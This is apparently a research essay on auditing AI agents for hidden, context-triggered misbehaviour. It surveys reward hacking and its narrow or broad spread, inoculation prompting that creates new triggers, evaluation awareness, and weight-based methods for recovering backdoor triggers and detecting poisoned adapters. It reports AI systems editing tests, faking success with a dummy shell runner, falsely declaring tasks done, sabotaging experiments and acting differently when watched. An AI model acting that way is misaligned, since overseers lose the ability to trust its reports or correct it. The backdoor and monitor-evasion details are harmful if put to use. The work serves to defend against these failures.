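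Test results put no bound on the rate for a scaffold outside the sample, because they would be the same whether that rate were 0% or 100%. An auditor who wants a separate bound of 0.03% for each of fifty scaffolds needs 500,000 runs and access to all fifty scaffolds.

More sophisticated statistics improve on this within limits. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a method for bounding the probability that the next input will reveal a failure unlike any seen so far. Testing can stop once that bound falls below a chosen threshold. The basic version requires independent test inputs from a single distribution. An extension allows for known differences between testing and deployment, for example by giving long test runs more weight if the auditor knows that customers' runs tend to be longer. But reweighting cannot account for a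 scaffold that contributed no test runs. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives similar guarantees for agents on multi-step tasks, but warns that these depend on modelling assumptions and "transport" assumptions (roughly, that results carry over from testing to deployment), which audits do not test.

Instead of counting failures, an evaluator can estimate the probability that each test query would elicit the bad behaviour, as in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). The risk tends to be concentrated in the few queries with the highest probabilities. The highest probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries increases, so the evaluator can use a small sample to forecast the risk in a large deployment. Forecasts of misuse risk for 90,000 queries, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

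That could help with the test-editing agent if its tendency grows gradually. With ten turns left, the probability of a test edit might already have risen from one in a million to one in a thousand, and an auditor who computed these probabilities would notice the increase before any edit occurred. If the probability jumps only when the counter reaches two, the auditor would find no warning in the earlier contexts.

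### Accidental triggers from ordinary training

Ordinary training can produce conditional dispositions that nobody intended, which makes the objection more worrying than it would be if only attackers created hidden triggers. In that case, developers might reasonably treat the triggers as a security problem and guard their training data.

The result closest to a scaffold-dependent disposition comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, as the test-editing agent does. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the experiment. MacDiarmid and colleagues first gave a model knowledge of certain reward hacks, either by training it on synthetic documents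 about them or by describing them in the prompt. Then they trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where those hacks worked. The model learned to use the hacks and also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to the coding tasks. Researchers call this spread from a narrow bad habit to much broader misbehaviour emergent misalignment.

The Anthropic researchers then tried to repair the model with standard safety training on chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment fell to zero on chat-like evaluations, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained on some agentic evaluations. For example, a model that had misbehaved in 30% of runs on such an evaluation could still misbehave in 21%. An auditor who tested only in chat would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

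However, the researchers found the remaining misalignment without a secret phrase, by running agentic tests that any competent auditor of a coding agent would also run. They also found that more diverse safety training was an effective mitigation, which suggests that the gap between chat and agentic behaviour came at least partly from the narrow range of prompts in the original safety training. This is evidence that a clean chat evaluation provides little information about how a model behaves as an agent, but not that the remaining misalignment was hard to find.

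Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reproduced the experiment with open models and got less consistent results. Their models reliably learned to reward hack but only sometimes became misaligned. One of the most misaligned, a version of Olmo 7B, had a misalignment rate of 65% on a test called Frame Colleague and 2.5% on a standard set of chat questions. These tests measure different behaviours, so the gap can't all be due to context. A comparison model trained the same way but with the hacks disabled also drifted slightly towards misalignment.

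Dubiński and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by asking the same questions with and without a cue. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of ordinary helpful conversations and examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes, without being asked to and without any warning. Then they asked eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, a hundred times each. One condition had no system prompt, and the other had one that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

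When 20% of the training data was insecure code, the coding-style prompt raised the rate of misaligned answers to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Without that prompt, the rates stayed below 0.4% and 2.1%, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. The questions were unrelated to programming, so only the answer format connected them to the insecure code.

| Training | Cue in the test | Misaligned answers with the cue | Without it |
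|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Format the answer as a Python string | 22.3% | under 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Same | 31.2% | under 2.1% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 benign examples | Same | 0.41% | near zero |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | The user is bored on a fishing trip | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users had requested for teaching | The request is for a class | 7.1% | near zero |

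The fish recipes test whether a trigger can arise when the good and bad examples look almost alike. In the training data, every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and all other recipes were safe. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but it gave some when the questions were reworded to mention fishing or the sea. It also did as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, so an auditor would not have found the problem by looking for a general drop in truthfulness.

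Mixing in good data might create a trigger because a model that behaves badly only in code-like contexts fits both kinds of data, while one that behaves badly everywhere does poorly on the benign examples. The benign examples therefore push training towards the conditional version. Dubiński and colleagues suggest something like this, distinguishing a general shift in behaviour from tendencies that depend on features of the context. Mixing and later safety training reduce the general shift but don't necessarily remove the conditional tendencies.

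The same experiment shows how misleading the statistical bound can be. A model with 10% insecure code in its training data gave no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions. With a hundred answers to each, those 800 clean runs would correctly put the failure rate on those questions below about 0.4%, but the model did give some misaligned answers under the coding-style prompt.

The third row of the table is the weakest of these results. Training on benign examples after the insecure code largely worked, leaving a misalignment rate of 0.41% when the cue was present. At that rate, an auditor who guessed the right cue and collected a hundred answers would still see no misalignment about two times out of three. A rate that low could matter in a large deployment, but it is far below the 22.3% that remained when the good and bad data were mixed.

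### When the repair becomes the trigger

Developers can also try to prevent emergent misalignment with inoculation prompting, which means adding an instruction to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour look requested. They hope the model will learn to misbehave only when told to. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that this reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude.

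In the smaller experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, the inoculation often created a new trigger. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under a system prompt telling it to be malicious and evil. The trained model gave misaligned answers under system prompts that asked it to be honest or seek the truth. Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code did so under the same prompts.

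Another experiment trained models on 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples. When a question included a particular formatting instruction, the models gave Hitler's name as their own in 31% of answers. The researchers then trained ten models with an inoculation prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", added to the training prompts. Without a system prompt, seven of the ten gave Hitler's name in at most 1% of answers. With the inoculation prompt, they did so nearly every time.

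Prompts that only resembled the inoculation prompt could have the same effect, and so could an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters. The results also varied widely between models trained identically except for the random seed. Under an instruction to be funny when roleplaying, some models never gave Hitler's name and others gave it up to 90% of the time.

These results may exaggerate the danger for production models. Dubiński and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, often written by another model, whereas reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs. When they trained GPT-4.1 on answers it had generated, misalignment under the inoculation prompt fell from 21.6% to 11.6%, and the similar and opposite prompts no longer caused any. Training DeepSeek-V3.1 on answers that included another model's reasoning reduced its misalignment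 rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Neither change eliminated the trigger, and the researchers did not test reinforcement learning.

### Reward hacking that stays narrow

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b with reinforcement learning on varied coding environments that a model could cheat, without first teaching either model about the cheats. Both models found cheats anyway. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before trying one, and in some tasks it replaced the program that runs shell commands with a dummy that always reported success.

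The habit spread to new environments, including a chess task in which a model can cheat against the engine, but not to other kinds of misbehaviour. On six misalignment tests from MacDiarmid and colleagues, covering behaviours such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious actors, scores were close to zero before and after training, except on one test that Kimi sometimes failed both times. Yudelson and Ivanov also told the models during training that reward hacking was evil, hoping that disobedience would make them more broadly misaligned, but this did not happen.

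This is evidence against the idea that reward hacking normally makes a model broadly misaligned. Both models do become broadly misaligned after supervised training on insecure code, so they aren't immune. A commenter on the post adds that several unpublished attempts to produce emergent misalignment by teaching reward hacking also failed, which would make the published successes look more typical than they are. But Yudelson and Ivanov say their training may have been too weak, and another commenter asks whether they tried using the training prompts as cues. If the misalignment was conditional in the way Dubiński and colleagues describe, the standard tests might have missed it.

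The narrow result is hardly reassuring for an auditor of the hypothetical coding agent, though. Test editing is a form of reward hacking, and Yudelson and Ivanov's trained models did plenty of reward hacking in coding environments while showing nothing wrong on personality questions. The dangerous disposition was therefore the scaffold-dependent one. An auditor who looked for a generally malicious character would have found nothing and might have stopped there.

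Even within agentic tasks, the model cheated only some of the time. In a maze environment, it could have found the file containing the reward function and exploited it. It did so on the few occasions when it opened the file, but in most runs it never looked. The context that triggers the cheating exists only after the agent opens that file, so an auditor who ran the maze a few times could easily conclude that the model plays it honestly.

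Reports from ordinary use suggest the same thing, though they are much less systematic. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher says cheating is quite common when models work on very difficult tasks in long-running scaffolds, but expects the post's problems to be much rarer in close collaboration on typical programming tasks. The researcher also found that Claude Opus 4.5 often declared a large task finished just before it ran out of context. With Opus 4.6, which has a limit of a million tokens, this tended to happen after perhaps 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. One possible explanation in the post is that training penalised runs that hit the limit. If so, this is a real counterpart to the invented turn counter, and an audit using only short tasks would never reach the relevant contexts.

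### Behaviour that depends on signs of grading

Sampling would fail more thoroughly than with any of these triggers if a model behaved well when the context suggested that someone would grade or monitor it, and badly otherwise. The audit itself would then cue good behaviour, so ten thousand clean runs would tightly bound the rate of bad behaviour only in contexts that look like audits.

OpenAI's Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, looked for the components of such a disposition in the company's o3 model. Their term "metagaming" covers any reasoning about rewards, graders or oversight that goes beyond the task as described. They examined a period of reinforcement learning that aimed only to improve capabilities and preceded any safety training. During that period, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote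 that it might be in an alignment evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests.

In one test, the model was told that it was in an evaluation and that a high score would block its deployment. A second version was the same except that a low score would block deployment. Reasoning about being evaluated increased over training only in the first version, where the model had an incentive to do badly on purpose. So the tendency depended on a single detail of the instructions, which an auditor would have no particular reason to vary.

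It is less clear how this reasoning affects behaviour. Earlier work on o3 found that its remarks about being tested causally affected how often it misbehaved. But during the training period that Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined, the rate of misaligned actions went up and down without a significant overall change, while metagaming increased. With later training, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% in a test about falsifying logs, where metagaming also fell, but rose from 1.7% to 10.8% in the test where high scores block deployment.

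Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell whether the fall to 0.7% reflects a model that learned to act well for good reasons or one that merely stopped writing down its reasoning about graders. They also warn that a model whose good behaviour depends on signs of monitoring may misbehave wherever it wrongly concludes that it isn't being monitored, for example in a setting with strict limits on data retention.

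Results from the simulated laboratory of Lynch and colleagues offer little support for a simple rule that models behave better when they suspect a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation in 12 of its 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. Sabotage was slightly more common when the model had voiced a suspicion, but the numbers are too small to establish much.

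### Guessing the trigger from the training data

An optimist can reply that accidental triggers, unlike random four-token phrases, are related to the training data. The models trained on insecure code misbehaved when the prompt looked like code, and the model trained on poisonous fish recipes misbehaved when someone mentioned fishing. Someone who knows the training data can therefore list a few likely cues and test them.

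The reply is especially strong for scaffolds. A laboratory trains its agents in a finite number of environments and has the software for all of them, so it can run the finished agent in each one while varying the turn limit, the tools and the format of the error messages. If the test-editing agent learned its habit under a twenty-turn limit, a few dozen runs in that environment would probably expose it, without any need to search the $5.8 \times 10^{18}$ phrases.

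Using the training data to guess the cues works less well for anyone outside the laboratory. External evaluators rarely if ever receive that data, and Dubiński and colleagues think that a practitioner who doesn't know the misaligned data is unlikely to guess the cues. Even people inside the laboratory may not know which data to worry about. If they had recognised the insecure code as a problem, they would presumably have removed it. They would have to try cues for every part of a very large, varied and mostly harmless collection. Software can do some of this work. Dubiński and colleagues mention SURF, which looks for unintended behaviours starting from the structure of the training data, but the laboratory would still have to provide the data.

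Resemblance to the training data is also a less reliable guide than the fish example suggests. Few people would have guessed that an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters would make a model call itself Hitler. After training on the same data, telling the model that its answer was for a class raised the rate of misaligned answers to 7.1% in GPT-4.1 but only to 0.3% in GPT-4o. Yudelson and Ivanov knew every environment their models had trained in, yet they expected cheating in some new environments where it hardly ever occurred. Their mistakes were harmless because they overestimated misbehaviour, but a developer facing the same uncertainty could just as easily underestimate it.

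The reply works fairly well for accidental triggers when the auditor has the training environments, and much less well without them. It does not help with deliberate backdoors, because an attacker can choose a phrase nobody would think to try and may keep the poisoned examples out of the records the laboratory shows to auditors.

It also changes the optimist's original claim, which was that access to the weights makes scaffold-dependent dispositions open to inspection. Here the useful knowledge comes from training records and environments, which require separate access. An auditor with those could find the test-editing habit by running the agent, without inspecting the weights. An auditor with only the weights and the base model would have to identify the trigger from them, and how often that is possible is an empirical question.

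## Reading the triggering condition from the weights alone

The clearest evidence that a triggering condition can sometimes be read from the weights alone comes from Khilar, an independent researcher whose preprint is the source of the "Quartz ledger:" example. Khilar trained small language models to respond to secret phrases, then recovered part of each phrase from the weights without running the suspect models. If this worked for triggers in general, the objection would be much weaker, because an auditor could learn what to test for instead of guessing.

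### A score for every token

A model that has learned to react to a particular word must process that word differently than it did before training. Khilar's method therefore measures how strongly training changed the model's response to each token in the vocabulary.

The auditor needs the suspect model, its base model and about six clean fine-tunes of that base for comparison. For each matrix, the auditor subtracts the weights of one clean fine-tune, the reference, from the suspect's weights to get $\Delta W$. Using a fine-tune as the reference instead of the base model cancels some of the changes that any fine-tuning would make.

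The auditor also needs a typical representation of each token at each layer. Khilar runs the trusted base model on each token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year" and "She explained that", and averages the vectors that arrive at each layer. If $x(k)$ is this average for token $k$, the raw score is the length of the vector that results from multiplying it by the weight difference:

$$s(k) = \lVert \Delta W\, x(k) \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2\,\bigl(v_i \cdot x(k)\bigr)^2}.$$

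The right-hand side is the singular value decomposition again. A token gets a high raw score if its representation points along the directions $v_i$ to which the matrix's response changed most. Khilar averages this score over the matrices that read from the residual stream, separately for attention and the MLP in each of layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, which gives each token ten scores.

These raw scores are nearly useless by themselves because fine-tunes of the same base model tend to amplify the same directions. When Khilar scored the vocabulary for two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the scores had a correlation of 0.78, which means they shared about 61% of their variance. A high score therefore mostly reflects the base model.

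What matters is whether a token's score is high for this model in particular. To find out, the auditor subtracts clean fine-tunes from one another, scores every token on each of those differences, and records the mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $d(k)$ for each token. Five clean models provide ten such pairs. The standardised score is

$$z(k) = \frac{s(k) - \mu(k)}{d(k)}.$$

As an invented example, suppose "however" has a raw score of 9 and "ledger" has a raw score of 3. Across clean pairs, "however" has a mean of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so its standardised score is only 0.5. "Ledger" has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so its standardised score is 8 and it now ranks far above "however". On three trigger designs where Khilar tried both scores, the standardised score recovered the trigger every time and the raw score never did.

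The method ranks each token by the highest of its ten standardised scores and returns the top token made up of at least three letters. In the "Quartz ledger:" model, the tokenizer splits the phrase into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon. The method ranks "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens without any information about the phrase, its length or whether a backdoor exists.

Khilar expects that an auditor who has the word "ledger" could confirm the backdoor in minutes by testing the obvious completions, but this may be optimistic. The word before "ledger" could be almost anything, although other parts of a trigger sometimes rank near the top too. The auditor must also test the right behaviour. This model's backdoor makes it agree with a user's wrong answer, so typing the full phrase before a plain question about the capital of Peru would presumably produce the right answer and not expose the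 backdoor.

### Fourteen backdoors and six phrases

Khilar wrote down the whole procedure before testing it on new trigger designs. The procedure returned a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. The two families differ in how they normalise vectors and store their weights, so the result doesn't depend on one architecture. The procedure also succeeded on all six backdoored versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar leaves these out of the count because they learned the underlying task poorly.

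The 14 models contain only six different phrases, because Khilar trained two or three models on each. If all 14 were independent tests, the formula for clean runs, applied here to successes, would put the true recovery rate above about 81%. Counting each phrase as one test would lower that bound to 61%. Even 61% is impressive when the alternative is a blind search through $5.8 \times 10^{18}$ phrases.

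The conditions were favourable, though. Every main result comes from a model of at most half a billion parameters and from one synthetic task, answering questions about capital cities. The triggers were short, fixed phrases that appeared in 12.5% of the training prompts. The method also needs clean fine-tunes of the same base model, though not necessarily on the suspect model's task. At 1.5 billion parameters, Khilar computed only raw scores, which ranked a trigger word between 370th and 666th in a vocabulary of about 152,000. Raw scores also failed on GPT-2-medium, where standardised scores worked, so those ranks are little evidence of whether the full method would work at the larger size. A trainer who knows the method can also defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

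The score might also be finding familiar words instead of triggers. Khilar included decoys, which are phrases that share a word with the trigger but are paired with honest answers. For "Quartz ledger:" these included "Quartz tally:", "Basalt ledger:" and "Safety ledger:". The decoys make the test harder in one respect, because a method that only detected unusual prefixes could return "tally" or "Basalt". But "ledger" occurs in three of the six prefixes and "tally" in only one, so "ledger" should also be more common in the training data, which could explain some of its lead.

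A control from the method's development suggests that frequency explains part of the score but not all. In three models with a backdoor for the phrase "Zenith protocol", the word "protocol" had raw ranks of 1, 3 and 5 relative to the base model. It ranked 107th in a twin trained to answer the phrase only honestly, and 18,686th in an ordinary clean fine-tune. Seeing the phrase in training seems to account for most of the rise in rank, and learning to misbehave on it for the rest.

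### Detection in larger models

Nobody has tried to recover triggers this way from a large model. There is more evidence on the easier task of detecting a backdoor without identifying its trigger.

Much of this work uses LoRA adapters, small sets of matrices that people distribute separately and add to a base model's weights. An adapter is already a weight difference, so the auditor doesn't need to subtract the base model's weights. In *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026), a detector that used only features of these matrices separated backdoored from clean adapters perfectly in three model families, including adapters it was not trained on. But detectors of this kind need labelled examples. Khilar describes one that required 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model.

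Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested whether much simpler statistics work at different scales. The adapters turned a model into a classifier that flags attempts to hijack another model through its prompt. In the backdoored versions, the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" made the classifier label a malicious prompt benign. Lelle measured the size of each weight difference, $\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$, adjusted it for the matrix's dimensions, and calculated how much the adjusted size varied across an adapter's matrices.

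The results are in AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Statistic | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in size across matrices | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.556 |
| Average size, all matrices | 0.983 | 0.684 | 1.000 |
| Average size, MLP matrices | 0.992 | 0.697 | 1.000 |
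| Clean and backdoored adapters tested | 4 and 30 | 4 and 19 | 3 and 3 |

At 7 billion parameters, the statistic that had worked perfectly at 1.5 billion correctly ordered only 49 of the 76 possible pairs of clean and backdoored adapters. The best of the 19 statistics Lelle tried, the average size of the MLP matrices, could catch 9 of the 19 backdoored adapters without flagging a clean one. The backdoor was no weaker in the larger model and needed fewer poisoned examples.

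In the larger model, variation from the random seed, which set the adapter's starting weights and the order of its training data, hid the backdoor's effect on the statistic. The backdoor shifted the statistic by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters in the smaller model, but by only about a quarter of a standard deviation in the larger one. The shift had shrunk by a factor of nearly nine, while the variation among clean adapters had roughly doubled.

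The Llama results show that model size alone doesn't determine which statistic works, since the best statistic for one small model was useless for another. They are also weak evidence that any statistic works on Llama. With three clean and three backdoored adapters, a statistic unrelated to backdoors would have a 1 in 20 chance of ranking all the backdoored ones above the clean ones.

TrojAI, a much larger programme announced in 2019 by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, reached a similar conclusion. It paid teams to build backdoor detectors and tested the detectors on unseen models. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), weight analysis works best on small models with reference sets and is considerably less effective on large, complex architectures. It also gives only the likelihood that a backdoor exists, without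 identifying a trigger that an auditor could check.

Some of TrojAI's results suggest that variety among models matters as much as scale. In one round of object-detection models, which used two architectures and a single dataset, a simple linear classifier on the weights had an AUC of 0.96. In a later round with several datasets and more varied architectures, its best AUC was 0.56, while a method that ran the models reached 0.93. Auditing real agents is more like the later round, since companies train agents on different data with different methods. TrojAI did not cover agentic systems or models with more than seven billion parameters.

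Khilar's method might still work on a large model despite these declines. Lelle's statistics reduce a whole matrix to one number, whereas Khilar's score keeps the direction associated with each token. A backdoor that barely changes a matrix's overall size could still change its response to one word. But training noise also affects each direction, and a large model has many more directions. Until someone tests the standardised score on models with several billion parameters, its success at half a billion is a poor basis for predictions about frontier agents.

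### A trace and a mechanism

Even where the score works, it does not locate the backdoor. Khilar restored every scanned weight to its base value, and the trigger still worked 97% of the time. The scan covers only some of the matrices in five layers, which makes this less surprising. Broader tests indicated that the behaviour is stored redundantly in roughly the first eight layers. No group of four consecutive layers was necessary for it, and Khilar had to reset 7, 9 or 15 layers, depending on the model, to remove it.

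The trace can also remain after the backdoor is gone. One Qwen model lost its backdoor during further training, yet Khilar's method still ranked its trigger first. The method therefore detects a correlate of the trigger, which can lead an auditor to the right phrase but can't establish that the phrase does anything.

Knowing the trigger word can still be enough to repair the model. Khilar edited the first six layers so that they no longer responded to the direction of the recovered token. Across 17 models, this lowered the backdoor's average success rate from 100% to 14%, whereas an epoch of clean fine-tuning left it at 99%. In a comparison on six designs, deleting the word from prompts worked slightly better than the edit. But deletion is an option only because the prompts don't need the word. For example, a question about the capital of Peru doesn't need the word "ledger". A coding scaffold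 can't delete its reports of failing tests, because the model needs them to fix the code.

Lelle also compared where the weights had changed with where the backdoor operated. The MLP's "gate" matrices had grown most in the backdoored adapters, but replacing the activations of its "down" matrices in the middle and later layers disrupted the backdoor slightly more. The trigger's success rate fell from 73% to 3% for "down" and to 10% for "gate". Lelle used 30 prompts, so those final rates represent one success and three, and the difference could easily be chance. There is better evidence that the MLP matters more than attention, since the same intervention on one of the main attention matrices did little.

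In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced a trigger through the whole of Gaperon-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model. Its developers had planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining, so that a three-word Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. The researchers recorded the model's activations on prompts with the phrase. They then replaced the phrase with noise, restored the recorded activations one component at a time, and measured how much of the preference for French returned.

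The model combines the phrase's nine tokens gradually. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads, which work separately within each layer, carry information about these tokens to the last position in the text. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for only 20% to 25%. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that simple classifiers trained to distinguish French from English text don't detect. The MLP in the last layer turns the signal into a preference for French words, and this step accounts for about 63% of the effect.

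This fits Khilar's finding that the trace appears in early layers, since the model has to detect a trigger before it can respond to it. The Gaperon trigger works at least 96% of the time for five of the six possible orders of its three words, but not when the tokens within the words are scrambled. Scoring tokens one by one would not reveal that rule. Searching the middle layers for signs of French would also be a poor way to find the behaviour.

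However, the researchers knew the phrase from the start, and their method needs it at every step, so it can only explain a trigger that an auditor has already found. They also studied only one phrase in one model, and studies differ on where backdoors are typically located. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that places them in early MLPs, in deeper layers, or in specialised attention heads, where disabling about 3% of the heads can be enough to suppress the behaviour.

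Bouger and colleagues also report a result that might let developers avoid the search. They gave six models of between one and eight billion parameters up to eight backdoors each, with three-word triggers for behaviours such as switching language or writing in capitals. Then they trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, while training on text without triggers did not. This effect tended to be stronger between backdoors whose removal changed the model's activations in similar ways.

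A developer could in principle remove an unknown backdoor by planting another and removing that one, but transfer was unreliable even among these closely related backdoors. In the same Llama model, two that produced fixed sentences mostly survived the removal of the others. All the triggers were strings of three unusual words, such as "Chai Noor Strudel", and most were planted in the same way. An agent that responds to failing tests and a low turn count may share little of its internal mechanism with these backdoored models.

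### From a phrase to a scaffold condition

Most planted triggers in this work are phrases that rarely appear in ordinary text. A scaffold condition could be spread across tool definitions, message formats and the history of a run, all of which the model encounters constantly. Reese and colleagues write that triggers based on conversational context make traditional detection methods impractical for large language models.

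One reason for optimism is that models often learn a simpler condition than the training data suggests. Lelle trained two models on the same trigger phrase. Qwen 2.5 1.5B learned to respond to almost any prefix that mentioned an RFC, but responded much less to the same kind of citation when it named a different standard. Llama 3.2 1B learned to respond to the word "per" at the start. It classified 85% to 90% of malicious prompts as benign when they began with "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", because its tokenizer splits "perfunctory" into pieces that start with the token for "per".

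A test-editing agent might take a similar shortcut. If it learned the habit in a single scaffold that always printed "turns remaining", that wording could trigger the behaviour instead of any understanding of limits. Khilar's method might then return "remaining". Someone with the training data would know the full wording but not which part mattered, so here the weights would provide information that the training records lack. Training in many scaffolds would make such a shortcut less useful, and the agent would be more likely to learn the general condition.

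A model may also not learn a shortcut. When Lelle used a longer trigger made mostly of common English words, the model learned a combination of several tokens. Khilar's method returns only tokens with three or more letters, so it would discard the "2" in "2 turns remaining" even if that were the important token.

To find a more general condition, the auditor would have to score features of contexts instead of tokens. One way would be to collect logs from many scaffolds and label them by features, such as whether a tool reported failing tests. For feature $j$, the auditor could run the base model on the logs and calculate

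$$x_j = \text{average vector with feature } j \;-\; \text{average vector without it},$$

then score $\lVert \Delta W\, x_j \rVert$ as before. This would not require knowing which feature is the trigger, but it would require including it in the list. The vocabulary provides Khilar with a complete list of tokens, and no comparable list exists for the features of a scaffold's contexts. Interpretability tools such as sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many candidate features, might supply part of one. Reese and colleagues found them promising, but say they can struggle to isolate backdoor features without labelled examples.

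Combinations are a further problem. The test-editing agent responds to failing tests and a low turn count together, but for any one matrix,

$$\Delta W (x_1 + x_2) = \Delta W x_1 + \Delta W x_2.$$

The change in response to both features is the sum of the changes for each, so it doesn't distinguish the pair from any other. The model computes the "and" in the nonlinear steps of the MLPs or in attention, which compares pairs of positions. Khilar tried scoring pairs of tokens using the attention matrices. The score failed, but Khilar later found a bug in it, so the idea remains untested.

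Scoring each feature separately could still shorten the search. With 30 features there are 4,060 possible sets of three, but if the scores narrowed the list to six features, only 20 sets would remain. An auditor could test all 20 by running the agent.

The comparison with clean models may be the hardest part to carry over. "Quartz ledger" stands out because ordinary training should not change how a model responds to it, but any competent coding agent has to learn about failing tests and limited turns. Suppose the suspect model's raw score for low turn counts is 12, while clean coding agents average 10 with a standard deviation of 2. The standardised score is then only 1, which about one clean agent in six would exceed if scores were normally distributed.

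The auditor could use comparison models that have never worked as coding agents, as Khilar did successfully with fine-tunes on unrelated tasks. But then everything the suspect had learned about programming would stand out, and the harmful condition would be one item in a long list of useful ones. Comparison agents from the same laboratory would cancel out the useful skills, but they might have learned to loosen tests in the same environments, and standardising against them would then remove that habit from the results too.

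## Reading the hidden behaviour by comparing a model with its base

An auditor may be able to find out how an agent misbehaves without finding out what triggers it. For example, an auditor who knew that a coding agent tends to weaken tests could compare the test files before and after every run, even without knowing that a low turn count is the trigger. The behaviour might also be easier to identify than the trigger, because the model eventually has to express the behaviour in output tokens, while the trigger can be spread over thousands of input tokens.

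Researchers look for the behaviour by comparing the suspect model with its base. They compare the two models' weights, their activations on the same text, or their next-token probabilities.

### Monitoring the directions that changed

Zhong and Raghunathan keep the top 20 singular vectors for each of the two matrices per layer that write into the residual stream, and use these directions as monitors. As the model processes ordinary requests, the monitors measure how closely each activation aligns with each direction and record the lowest and highest values so far. They flag any request with a value outside the recorded range, then widen the range to include that value.

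False alarms become rarer as requests accumulate. After $n-1$ ordinary requests, the next one has about a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum on a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers would have 1,280 directions, so the bound would drop below 1% after 256,000 requests.

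Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models with a backdoor that makes them comply with harmful requests. In eight of nine setups, it flagged at least 93% of the triggered completions, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary requests. In the ninth, it flagged only 67%. The researchers think this rate was lower because the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in ordinary traffic. They got a much better result with different trigger words.

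Most features of a scaffold's contexts are more like "2024" than a secret phrase. Coding agents, for example, often encounter failing tests. If the traffic used to set the normal range already included runs in which the agent loosened a test, later runs of the same kind could fall inside that range and go unflagged. If it included none, the monitor might catch the first such run at a customer's site, but it would not warn an auditor before deployment.

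An auditor can also read the most extreme transcripts instead of waiting for alarms. Zhong and Raghunathan passed a million chat transcripts through three open models, collected those with the highest and lowest values along each direction, and had GPT-5.1 summarise what they had in common. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 of the summaries mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo 7B and two for Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers gave each model 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

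This example shows a behaviour being named first and confirmed afterwards, without anyone having to guess that emoji were worth checking. However, the method can miss things. Between 1.7% and 3.7% of OLMo's fine-tuning examples had political content, yet none of its directions had a political summary. The researchers suggest that this data may not have changed the model's behaviour. They also acknowledge that they can find only behaviours that occur in the transcripts, so they would miss a backdoor if no transcript included its trigger. A million chat transcripts would therefore be useless for finding the test-editing agent's habit, though the same number of logs from real coding runs might well include it.

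### From a direction to a list of words

The transcripts serve only to interpret the directions, but a model already has its own way of turning a vector into words. After the last layer, it multiplies the residual stream by an "unembedding" matrix, which has one row $w_q$ for each token $q$. The result is a score for every token, called a logit, and the model converts these logits into probabilities. The logit lens applies this last step to a direction $x$ from the middle of the network. With the rescaling left out, the score for token $q$ is

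$$\text{logit lens:} \quad w_q \cdot x.$$

Sorting the vocabulary by this score gives a ranked list of tokens. If "skip" and "assert" came near the top for a direction that training had strengthened, an auditor of the coding agent would have something to investigate.

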